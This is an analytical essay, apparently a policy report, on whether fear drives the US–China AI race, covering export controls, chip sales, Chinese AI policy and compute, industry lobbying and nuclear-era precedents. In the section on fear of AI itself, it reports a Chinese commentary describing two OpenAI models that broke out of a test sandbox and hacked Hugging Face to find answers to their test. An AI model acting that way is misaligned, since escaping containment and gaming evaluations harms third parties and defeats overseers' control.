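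Company leaders use the same mixture, and they also have commercial reasons to. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI telling the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030."

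In November 2026, just after returning from a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models to break into computer systems, and that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against these models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

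Bessent expressed fear of Chinese AI, but the danger he named does not depend on China getting far enough ahead to impose its will on the United States, since a hacker can do harm with a model that is months behind the best. A guarantee that neither country could dominate the other would therefore do little to reduce this danger, or to reassure people whose main worry is that the Chinese government will use AI to watch its own citizens. American officials may sincerely fear Chinese AI and still have little interest in the kind of guarantee that is supposed to end the race.

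### The chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. These controls are better evidence of American motives than speeches are, because they cost American companies sales. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind them in September 2022. The United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, he said, but for technologies as fundamental as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

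Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. It would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made the most advanced chips, such as logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and beyond. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recorded that, at a public briefing the following week, officials linked the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead.

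In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by arguing that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. These are all fears about Chinese power, over other countries or over China's own people. But none depends on AGI or a decisive advantage, and the rules came out almost two months before ChatGPT. Fear of a Chinese superintelligence may have become a reason to keep the controls, but the government did not give it as a reason for introducing them.

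Sullivan's standard is harder to classify. A country that wanted only to be safe could stop once its lead was big enough, but a country that wants a lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point. Under that standard, Chinese restraint would also do little to change American policy, much as a country in a prisoner's dilemma competes whatever the other side does. But a cautious government that didn't know how big a lead it needed might also seek the biggest one it could get. Sullivan did think the competition had limits. After leaving office, he summed up the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict.

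The controls then grew unevenly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from industry and American allies and describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls on China, "albeit in fits and starts."

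A large gap remained because Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The government moved to close it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

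"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. The largest AI data centres have more than a hundred thousand chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for modest projects without triggering the rule, but not nearly enough to train a leading model.

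The Bureau of Industry and Security again gives security as its reason, warning that China could use rented chips to train or run models that help with weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. This is closer to a fear of advanced AI itself than the reasons given in 2022, which mostly concerned military equipment and surveillance. But the bureau still describes particular military and intelligence uses rather than a lead that nobody could overcome.

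### Exceptions for trade

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that it was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. If officials believed that superintelligence was near and that whoever built it first would rule everyone else, a share of the revenue would be a very poor reason to sell a rival the main input needed to build it.

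There is also a strategic argument for the sales. Lee and Thompson (2026) set out both sides in *The five most important debates in AI right now*. Opponents compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and argue that anything a Chinese technology company buys is effectively available to the army. Supporters think that refusing to sell makes American companies poorer and gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. They would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American products, and they expect the race to go to the country whose technology the world uses, rather than the one with the best model at a given moment.

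Some of this argument is about profit and influence, but an official who feared China could also accept the part about dependence, because a China that relied on American chips would be easier to hold back later. The H200 sales therefore don't prove that officials are indifferent to Chinese power. They do suggest that the officials who approved them don't expect a decisive advantage soon, or don't believe that this many chips would bring China much closer to one. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders as the country tried to develop its own chips, so the policy has so far given China much less computing power than it might have.

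The rule of November 2026 has exceptions too. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which decide what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted, but chips going to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The government may have more confidence in American companies, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over foreign competitors in those markets. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology," which is a commercial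 aim.

The timing of the rule raises further doubts about how much of it fear can explain. For about four years, the government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China without a comparable limit on renting them abroad. It acted after a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal, and Morrison Foerster reports that observers were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress. Chinese companies' ability to rent chips was a security problem both before and after the scandal. The government acted in the autumn of 2026 at least partly because leaving the problem alone had become politically riskier.

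The government was also divided. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences over chip restrictions between the Treasury and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, but then played them down. Fear of China may influence one department much more than another.

### What a public reason can prove

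Politicians choose their public arguments partly for their effect, and fear of China has been an effective one in Washington. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Abiri, a law professor, argues that leads in AI disappear within months, so a country gains little security by giving up safeguards for speed. On this view, the argument that safeguards would let China win persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may be so, but people often sincerely believe bad arguments, and those who benefit from this one may still fear China.

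The export controls are stronger evidence of fear than the speeches. Administrations of both parties have given up some sales in a huge market to keep the best chips from China, which would be odd if the fear were only rhetoric. The choice of targets is weaker evidence. Britain and Japan can buy the chips that China can't, which suggests fear of China in particular, but neither country is close enough to the frontier to threaten American leadership. A government that wanted only dominance might also let them buy the chips.

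Anonymous surveys could provide better evidence of the motive by asking officials what they expect China to do with a lead, and whether they would still want to race if they were sure China had stopped. The second question matters more for an international institution, and officials rarely have to answer it in public. Their speeches and the controls together make it likely that fear of Chinese military power is a real motive in Washington. The evidence that they fear a decisive Chinese lead is weaker. Aschenbrenner states that fear outright, but the official reasons for the controls mostly concern more ordinary dangers, and the decision to sell H200s is hard to reconcile with fear of a decisive lead.

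## Is China racing, and does it fear American power?

Mutual fear can drive an AI race only if both countries are racing. Since 2017, China's official goal has been to become a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. It could pursue that goal without trying to build superintelligence before the United States does, and researchers disagree about whether it is trying to.

### The case that China is not racing

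Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing. His 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction," concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). His article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. It adds that many of the people who warn about China stand to profit from looser regulation or from their own investments.

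This is a good reason to distrust the story, but it doesn't show what China is doing. A company can profit from a true warning, and a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep that secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

China's behaviour is better evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. There is some secrecy, however. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, 周 (2026) notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all published the full weights of their leading models, so anyone can download and run them. A government that expected the best model to decide who rules the world would be very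 unlikely to let American companies have it. Still, open release also suits a country that is behind and wants users, and it could stop if China took the lead.

Official policy also puts more emphasis on using AI than on reaching a particular level of capability. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan's main targets are for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also supports research on better models and chips, but none of its headline targets is for AGI or superintelligence. A few months earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that China's AI effort should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications.

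Some Chinese scholars think the United States is pursuing the wrong goal in AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di describes "AI plus" as a pragmatic search for useful, specialised systems, and compares the American boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Jiang Yuhao argues in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that huge spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the information technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Leaders who shared these views would see little point in a race to superintelligence, but we can't infer what China's leaders think from two scholars.

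But Di also describes a country with ambition. He likens China's free models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside," because they draw in foreign developers and poorer countries first and build dominance from there. This motive is gain rather than fear, and it would remain under any guarantee about superintelligence.

### What China's data centres can and can't show

A serious attempt at superintelligence would need an enormous amount of compute, so the size of China's data centres gives a rough indication of its plans. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI study (Cottier and Bye, 2026), examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out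 how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They used Huawei's sales figures to help estimate which chips were inside.

The study estimates that the chips operating at Horinger were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The study also estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each worth about three-quarters of an H100. In one place, all of these chips would have equalled around 690,000 H100s, or roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2.

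Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. China has at least two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed it, and Chinese companies rent a great deal of compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may now be too high, because the United States began to require licences for much of this business a few weeks after it came out.

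All this makes it unlikely that China could win a race soon. It is much weaker evidence of whether China's leaders want to, because American export controls are a large part of why Chinese data centres are small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think the controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips depend on, as it can get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

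### Signs that China is racing, or could start

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the final aim. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from the Georgetown research centre about an NBC News report, says Alibaba's position challenges the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

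Talk of this kind has since become more common. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea." The same post describes Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled," meaning that they take seriously the idea of AI that matches people, but not yet AI far beyond them. If this one observer's impression is right, these companies want much the same technology as their American rivals but don't expect it to let one country dominate the rest.

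The ideas behind the American race are also available to ordinary Chinese readers. In August 2026, the website Sina Finance ran a column by 余 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, that explained Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in plain language. It covered his forecasts of AGI by 2030, an intelligence explosion and a technological contest between nations. The column treats superintelligence escaping human control as the most urgent danger, ahead of the United States controlling superintelligence.

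A company's goals are not necessarily the party's. But in the United States, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI only a few months after a former employee published essays on the subject. China could act on a similar idea faster, because the party can direct companies, banks and chip supplies if its leaders become convinced.

The state is already spending heavily. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that the industry ministry plans to expand computing capacity with $532 billion of investment over five years, and that DeepSeek intends to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. 周 puts the planned cost of Stargate, a single American data centre programme, at $500 billion. China also has an advantage in electricity, and Tian and Wen (2026) think this could help it narrow the gap with the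 US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). But putting AI in every factory and hospital would also require power and data centres, so the spending fits the AI+ plan about as well as it fits a race.

China's drive to make its own chips is more revealing. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they could get them under licence, and Bessent, as noted earlier, said they had placed few orders for the H200. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a few years away and would decide everything, they would presumably want all the H200s they could get and worry about Huawei later. Passing them up slows China now but makes it more independent later. That choice makes much more sense for a government that expects a long contest and fears Washington could cut off its supplies than for one that is sprinting.

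### Could the United States provoke a race?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They worry that if American leaders keep saying that the winner takes everything, and build as though they believe it, Chinese leaders may decide that they must not let the Americans win, and the United States would then have created the rival it feared. They also compare the technology industry's warnings about China to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

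The case that China isn't racing is stronger than the case that it could be provoked into racing, since the second is a prediction. Chips are a partial precedent for such a reaction. The American export controls of 2022 gave China a much stronger reason to spend on its own chip industry, and it has done so, although it was trying to become self-sufficient well before then. But American commissions and officials have talked about winning the AI competition since at least 2021, and China has still not visibly begun a crash programme, which is some evidence against the prediction. Perhaps its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, or don't believe the Americans are close to it. Either view could change quickly after a dramatic advance in an American laboratory, whatever American politicians were saying.

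If Rendall and colleagues are right, the situation is more hopeful than if both countries were already committed to a race, as is usually assumed. A government that has not started racing is easier to persuade than one that has, because it has no huge programme to give up and no institutions that depend on one. The United States could also do some of this persuading alone, by changing what it says and does.

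### How Beijing sees American power

Even if China isn't racing, its leaders may fear what the United States would do with a commanding lead. They clearly distrust American power in general. In March 2023 Xi told delegates to a political conference in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, which had created unprecedented difficulties for its development. A month earlier the foreign ministry had published a paper, *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which treats American control of technology as a form of hegemony alongside military and economic power.

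Beijing reads the chip controls the same way. When the United States introduced them in October 2022, it said it was keeping advanced chips away from weapons programmes. China's foreign ministry said Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology. Sullivan had spoken three weeks earlier of "as large of a lead as possible," which made the Chinese reading easier to believe.

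An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, repeated the complaint in November 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) blames "certain countries" for treating AI as a national security matter and a political tool. It says these countries have imposed successive rounds of export controls, formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations and forced a single set of values on others. The essay does not name the United States, but the reference is clear.

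The complaint about clubs and values suggests how American talk of a coalition of democracies sounds in Beijing. Supporters think such a coalition would keep a dangerous technology out of the hands of dictators, but the Communist Party would see a group of rich countries that defined China's political system as the problem. Some versions of the idea would alarm any government in China's position. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. He was a private citizen, but Chinese officials cannot be sure that people in Washington who admired his essays disagreed with that assumption.

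周 takes a calmer view and describes Stargate as an attempt to consolidate America's competitive advantage. 周 also cites foreign reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. 周 sees this as a sign of deep conflict inside the American government over who controls AI. A rival can't easily rely on promises from a government that is arguing with its own companies about that control.

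Most of these complaints are about being held back. China objects that the United States denies it chips, splits supply chains and writes rules without it. The *Qiushi* essay cites the World Bank as saying that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, and it presents this as unjust to poorer countries. The fear explanation depends on a different concern, that an American superintelligence will disarm China and dictate terms to it.

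The two fears may be connected, because a government that expects a rival to use its present power to hold it back has good reason to expect worse if the rival becomes far stronger. Chinese officials also object to countries that put their own security above the security of others. The *Qiushi* essay uses this wording, and so does 钟言 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the journal's website. This objection comes close to describing the security dilemma, at least from one side. But public Chinese texts are much better evidence of a general fear of American power than of a specific fear of an American decisive advantage.

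An international institution that guaranteed only that neither country could dominate the other would leave the chip controls in place, and Beijing might regard the guarantee as a promise to keep China permanently second. To answer China's actual complaints, the institution would probably also have to offer access to chips or models, or a real share in writing the rules.

### Fear of AI itself

The *Qiushi* essay attracted attention abroad mainly for a different passage. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, which could threaten human survival. The essay argues that no country can manage such risks alone because they cross borders. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest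 language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in an extract, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was probably not one editor's mistake.

A July 2026 commentary by 钟言 discusses an incident in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. The commentary compares them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. It concludes that loss of control is a real risk, and it blames the American habit of letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)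 reports that by September, Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic.

Neither text calls for a slowdown. 钟言 says that refusing to develop AI is certainly not the right response. 青原 wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment while keeping AI under human control at all times. 青原 also suggests that countries build trust by working first on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. Warnings about American recklessness also help present China as the responsible power. An official who wrote them might be sincerely worried, or might mainly want other countries to prefer Chinese leadership on AI governance.

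Fear of AI and fear of American power are easy to confuse because both give Beijing a reason to want American companies to slow down, but they call for different remedies. If Chinese leaders fear that the United States will use a superintelligence against them, a promise to share the leading model, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would help. Better methods for controlling AI would not, because these leaders fear a superintelligence that obeys the United States. If they instead fear that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, sharing safety research would help, but sharing the model would put a dangerous system in two countries instead of one.

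Fear of a rival's lead gives a government a reason to hurry, while fear of a catastrophe gives it a reason to pause, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If the *Qiushi* passage reflects what Chinese leaders believe, they may be closer to accepting a pause than American advocates of racing assume. But the essay also says that declining trust between the major powers makes it hard for them to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. Fear of American power could therefore stop China from acting on its fear of AI, even if it fears AI more.

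### What outsiders can't know

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence whether Xi and his colleagues expect superintelligence, or what they think the United States would do with it. *Qiushi* is an authoritative journal, but an essay in it is not a policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take this one as the journal's own view. Leaders can also approve a text because it will sound good abroad or suits an argument they are having at home.

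Translation adds to the difficulty. The essay's phrase for an intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and a Chinese reader might not connect it with AI that rapidly improves itself. The American government has created a similar ambiguity by using "Super Intelligence" for all AI. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it respected the name change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This polite comment on American terminology is not evidence that Beijing plans to build superintelligence.

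Even facts about equipment are hard to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without collecting more information about who buys and rents it. Information about China is hard to get on subjects other than AI, too. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* features an essay by Jonah Victor on the country's "thickening information fog," and the American intelligence journal *Studies in Intelligence* also published extracts from the essay.

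Some changes would still be visible from outside and hard to fake. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, bought every H200 it was allowed to buy and gave most of the country's chips to one laboratory, that would suggest it thought a decisive advantage was close. As of early December 2026, Chinese companies were still publishing their models and ordering few H200s.

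## What besides fear drives the race, and how can the causes be told apart?

Companies compete for customers, investors want returns, and governments want prestige, prosperity or dominance. Any of these motives can make a country hurry even if it isn't afraid of its rival, but the events that speed it up or slow it down should differ depending on the motive.

### Other reasons to hurry

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to beat Google. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later, two of OpenAI's founders told Musk they shared his worry about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They show a fear of concentrated power, but the feared rival was another company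 rather than China.

AI developers also depend on investors, and a company that slows down may struggle to pay for its next data centre. Ferguson thinks only money and physical limits restrain the two races, because neither is meaningfully regulated. If he is right, a loss of investor confidence could slow American AI development even without an agreement with China.

Prestige may also drive the race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a 2022 study by Barnhart, who argued that prestige helped drive the Space Race and might drive the AI rivalry too. In a recorded meeting in 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space, and that only the contest with the Soviet Union justified the expense. After American astronauts reached the Moon, NASA cancelled three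 of the later landings it had planned.

A government that wants economic growth has less reason to care about being first, because its factories and hospitals can use good AI no matter who invented it. If it wants to dominate other countries, we should expect it to care a great deal about being first and to keep widening its lead even when its rival is weak.

| Main cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
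| Fear of the rival country | The pace rises on news of the rival's progress and falls when the rival lags |
| Competition between firms | American firms race each other even with China far behind |
| Investors' expectations | Spending follows the supply of capital |
| Prestige | Countries chase visible firsts and lose interest once someone has won |
| Economic growth | Governments care more about adoption than about having the best model |
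| The wish to dominate | The leader widens its lead however weak the rival is |

### What sets the pace?

The way American firms have behaved since 2022 fits commercial rivalry well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers treated it as an emergency. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented one based on OpenAI's technology. Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Baidu's chatbot, the best-known Chinese answer to ChatGPT, did not come out until March. The American companies were already rushing and making mistakes before they had a serious Chinese competitor in chatbots.

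In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems nearly as well as the best American systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it invigorating to have a new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. News from China therefore did speed up an American company, but Altman could have said the same about a good model from Google. The biggest spending plan of the time, the $500 billion Stargate programme, owed little to R1. OpenAI and its partners announced it the day after R1's release, almost a week before the model alarmed the stock market. Investors then sold shares in Nvidia because they thought cheaper models might need fewer chips. They apparently did not expect the United States to respond with an enormous national effort, which would have needed more chips.

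R1 had a clearer effect on what politicians said. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that President Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. But as Transformer points out, Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model could have helped him defend the decision but is very unlikely to have caused it.

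The prediction also implies that fear should ease when the rival lags. Chinese models are seven to nine months behind, and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet American companies have shown little sign of slowing down because of their lead. In September 2026, three of the companies' leaders did call for a slowdown, but they wanted to give safety measures time to catch up and were not responding to China's weakness.

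This counts against a simple version of the fear explanation. But a country that is ahead might still race out of fear if it thought a spy or a single discovery could wipe out its lead. It might also do so if it thought an intelligence explosion was near, because a lead of a few months could then be either decisive or worthless. Fear can therefore explain a fast pace whether the rival is close or far behind, so the pace is a much weaker test of whether fear drives the race.

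The desire for economic growth explains more of the race in China than in the United States. China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in *People's Daily*, a state newspaper. According to Transformer, the most urgent purpose of the AI+ plan is to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The new five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted attempt to bring the country's compute under central control, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised far less than OpenAI. Its funding rounds and stock market listing had brought in about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

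Prestige is harder to test because governments boast about rankings and would probably do so whatever their main motive. AI also has no single visible goal like a Moon landing, so a country racing for prestige can't be sure when it has won. The evidence for a wish to dominate consists mostly of statements, mainly from Washington. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." An official with that aim would welcome China's weakness but have no reason to slow down because of it.

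### Who benefits from the story of a race?

If companies spread fear of China because it is useful to them, fear and profit are not separate explanations. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of Transformer's investigation is based on the paper. One of the paper's authors wrote the investigation and another edits Transformer, so the two sources are not independent.

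The article draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, government contracts, political donations and interviews with specialists on China. Some of its examples are much older than the present boom. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He told senators that restricting facial recognition and similar technologies would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

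Later examples involve more money. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, another company that pushed for military AI to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness* that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. OpenAI mentioned China over 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, using the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

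Companies have also used the story to fight particular laws. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test the safety of powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has found similar arguments in disputes over competition law, data privacy and state support for industry.

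The investigation's striking cases don't establish how much the lobbying changed. They don't show how often companies mentioned China when it didn't help them, or what officials would have believed without the lobbying. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, offers some evidence about who influenced whom. Industry representatives argued that lightly regulated AI development protected American values, and several senators then took up the idea. But those senators may already have believed it and welcomed the support.

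Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Nvidia, unlike Anthropic, opposes tighter chip controls and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business interests. Still, people who sincerely feared China could disagree in the same way, and the two companies have different customers.

The story of an AI race can serve someone's interests and still be true. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticizes Washington's strategy but grants that the competition and the risks are real. Transformer also accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Whether the story is true depends on what China is doing, and the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. The lobbying is evidence about where American fear comes from, which might partly be American commercial interests.

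But the government had its own reasons to be afraid. American defence circles became alarmed in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. As the Biden administration was leaving office in January 2025, Axios reported that its senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private" about China. They talked about misinformation and lost jobs, but said every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

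The Axios account is some of the better evidence that officials in Biden's White House really feared China, whoever had encouraged that fear. Officials who used fear of China only to persuade the public would have had less reason to stress it when nobody could quote them by name. A background conversation with a reporter isn't fully private, though, because the official still hopes to influence the story.

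### What happened when earlier fears ended?

In two earlier weapons programmes, the original fear turned out to be mistaken while the work was still under way. Both programmes continued.

The Manhattan Project began because scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project the next month because he no longer saw a reason for it. No other scientist is known to have resigned for that reason. The work became more urgent over the following months, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

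Rotblat later gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others worried about their careers, and some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. The project's oversight committee had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target as early as May 1943. Some officials also expected the bomb to be useful against the Soviet Union, partly out of a new fear and partly in the hope of gain.

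By the time the fear of Germany ended, other people had found other uses for the bomb, which is a discouraging lesson for AI. The lesson applies only in part, because the United States was still at war. A country at peace might find it easier to stop once its first reason has gone, although many more people would have a reason to continue developing a commercial technology.

The "missile gap" was a feared Soviet lead that never existed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, with the help of photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States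 had.

The United States went on building anyway, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. In a speech that year Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary throughout the build-up, said that the force was larger than the country needed. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, and the United States had insured itself against that. He also thought the American build-up had helped to provoke the Soviet one that followed. Kennedy's campaign promises and an air force that wanted even more missiles also made a smaller programme politically difficult.

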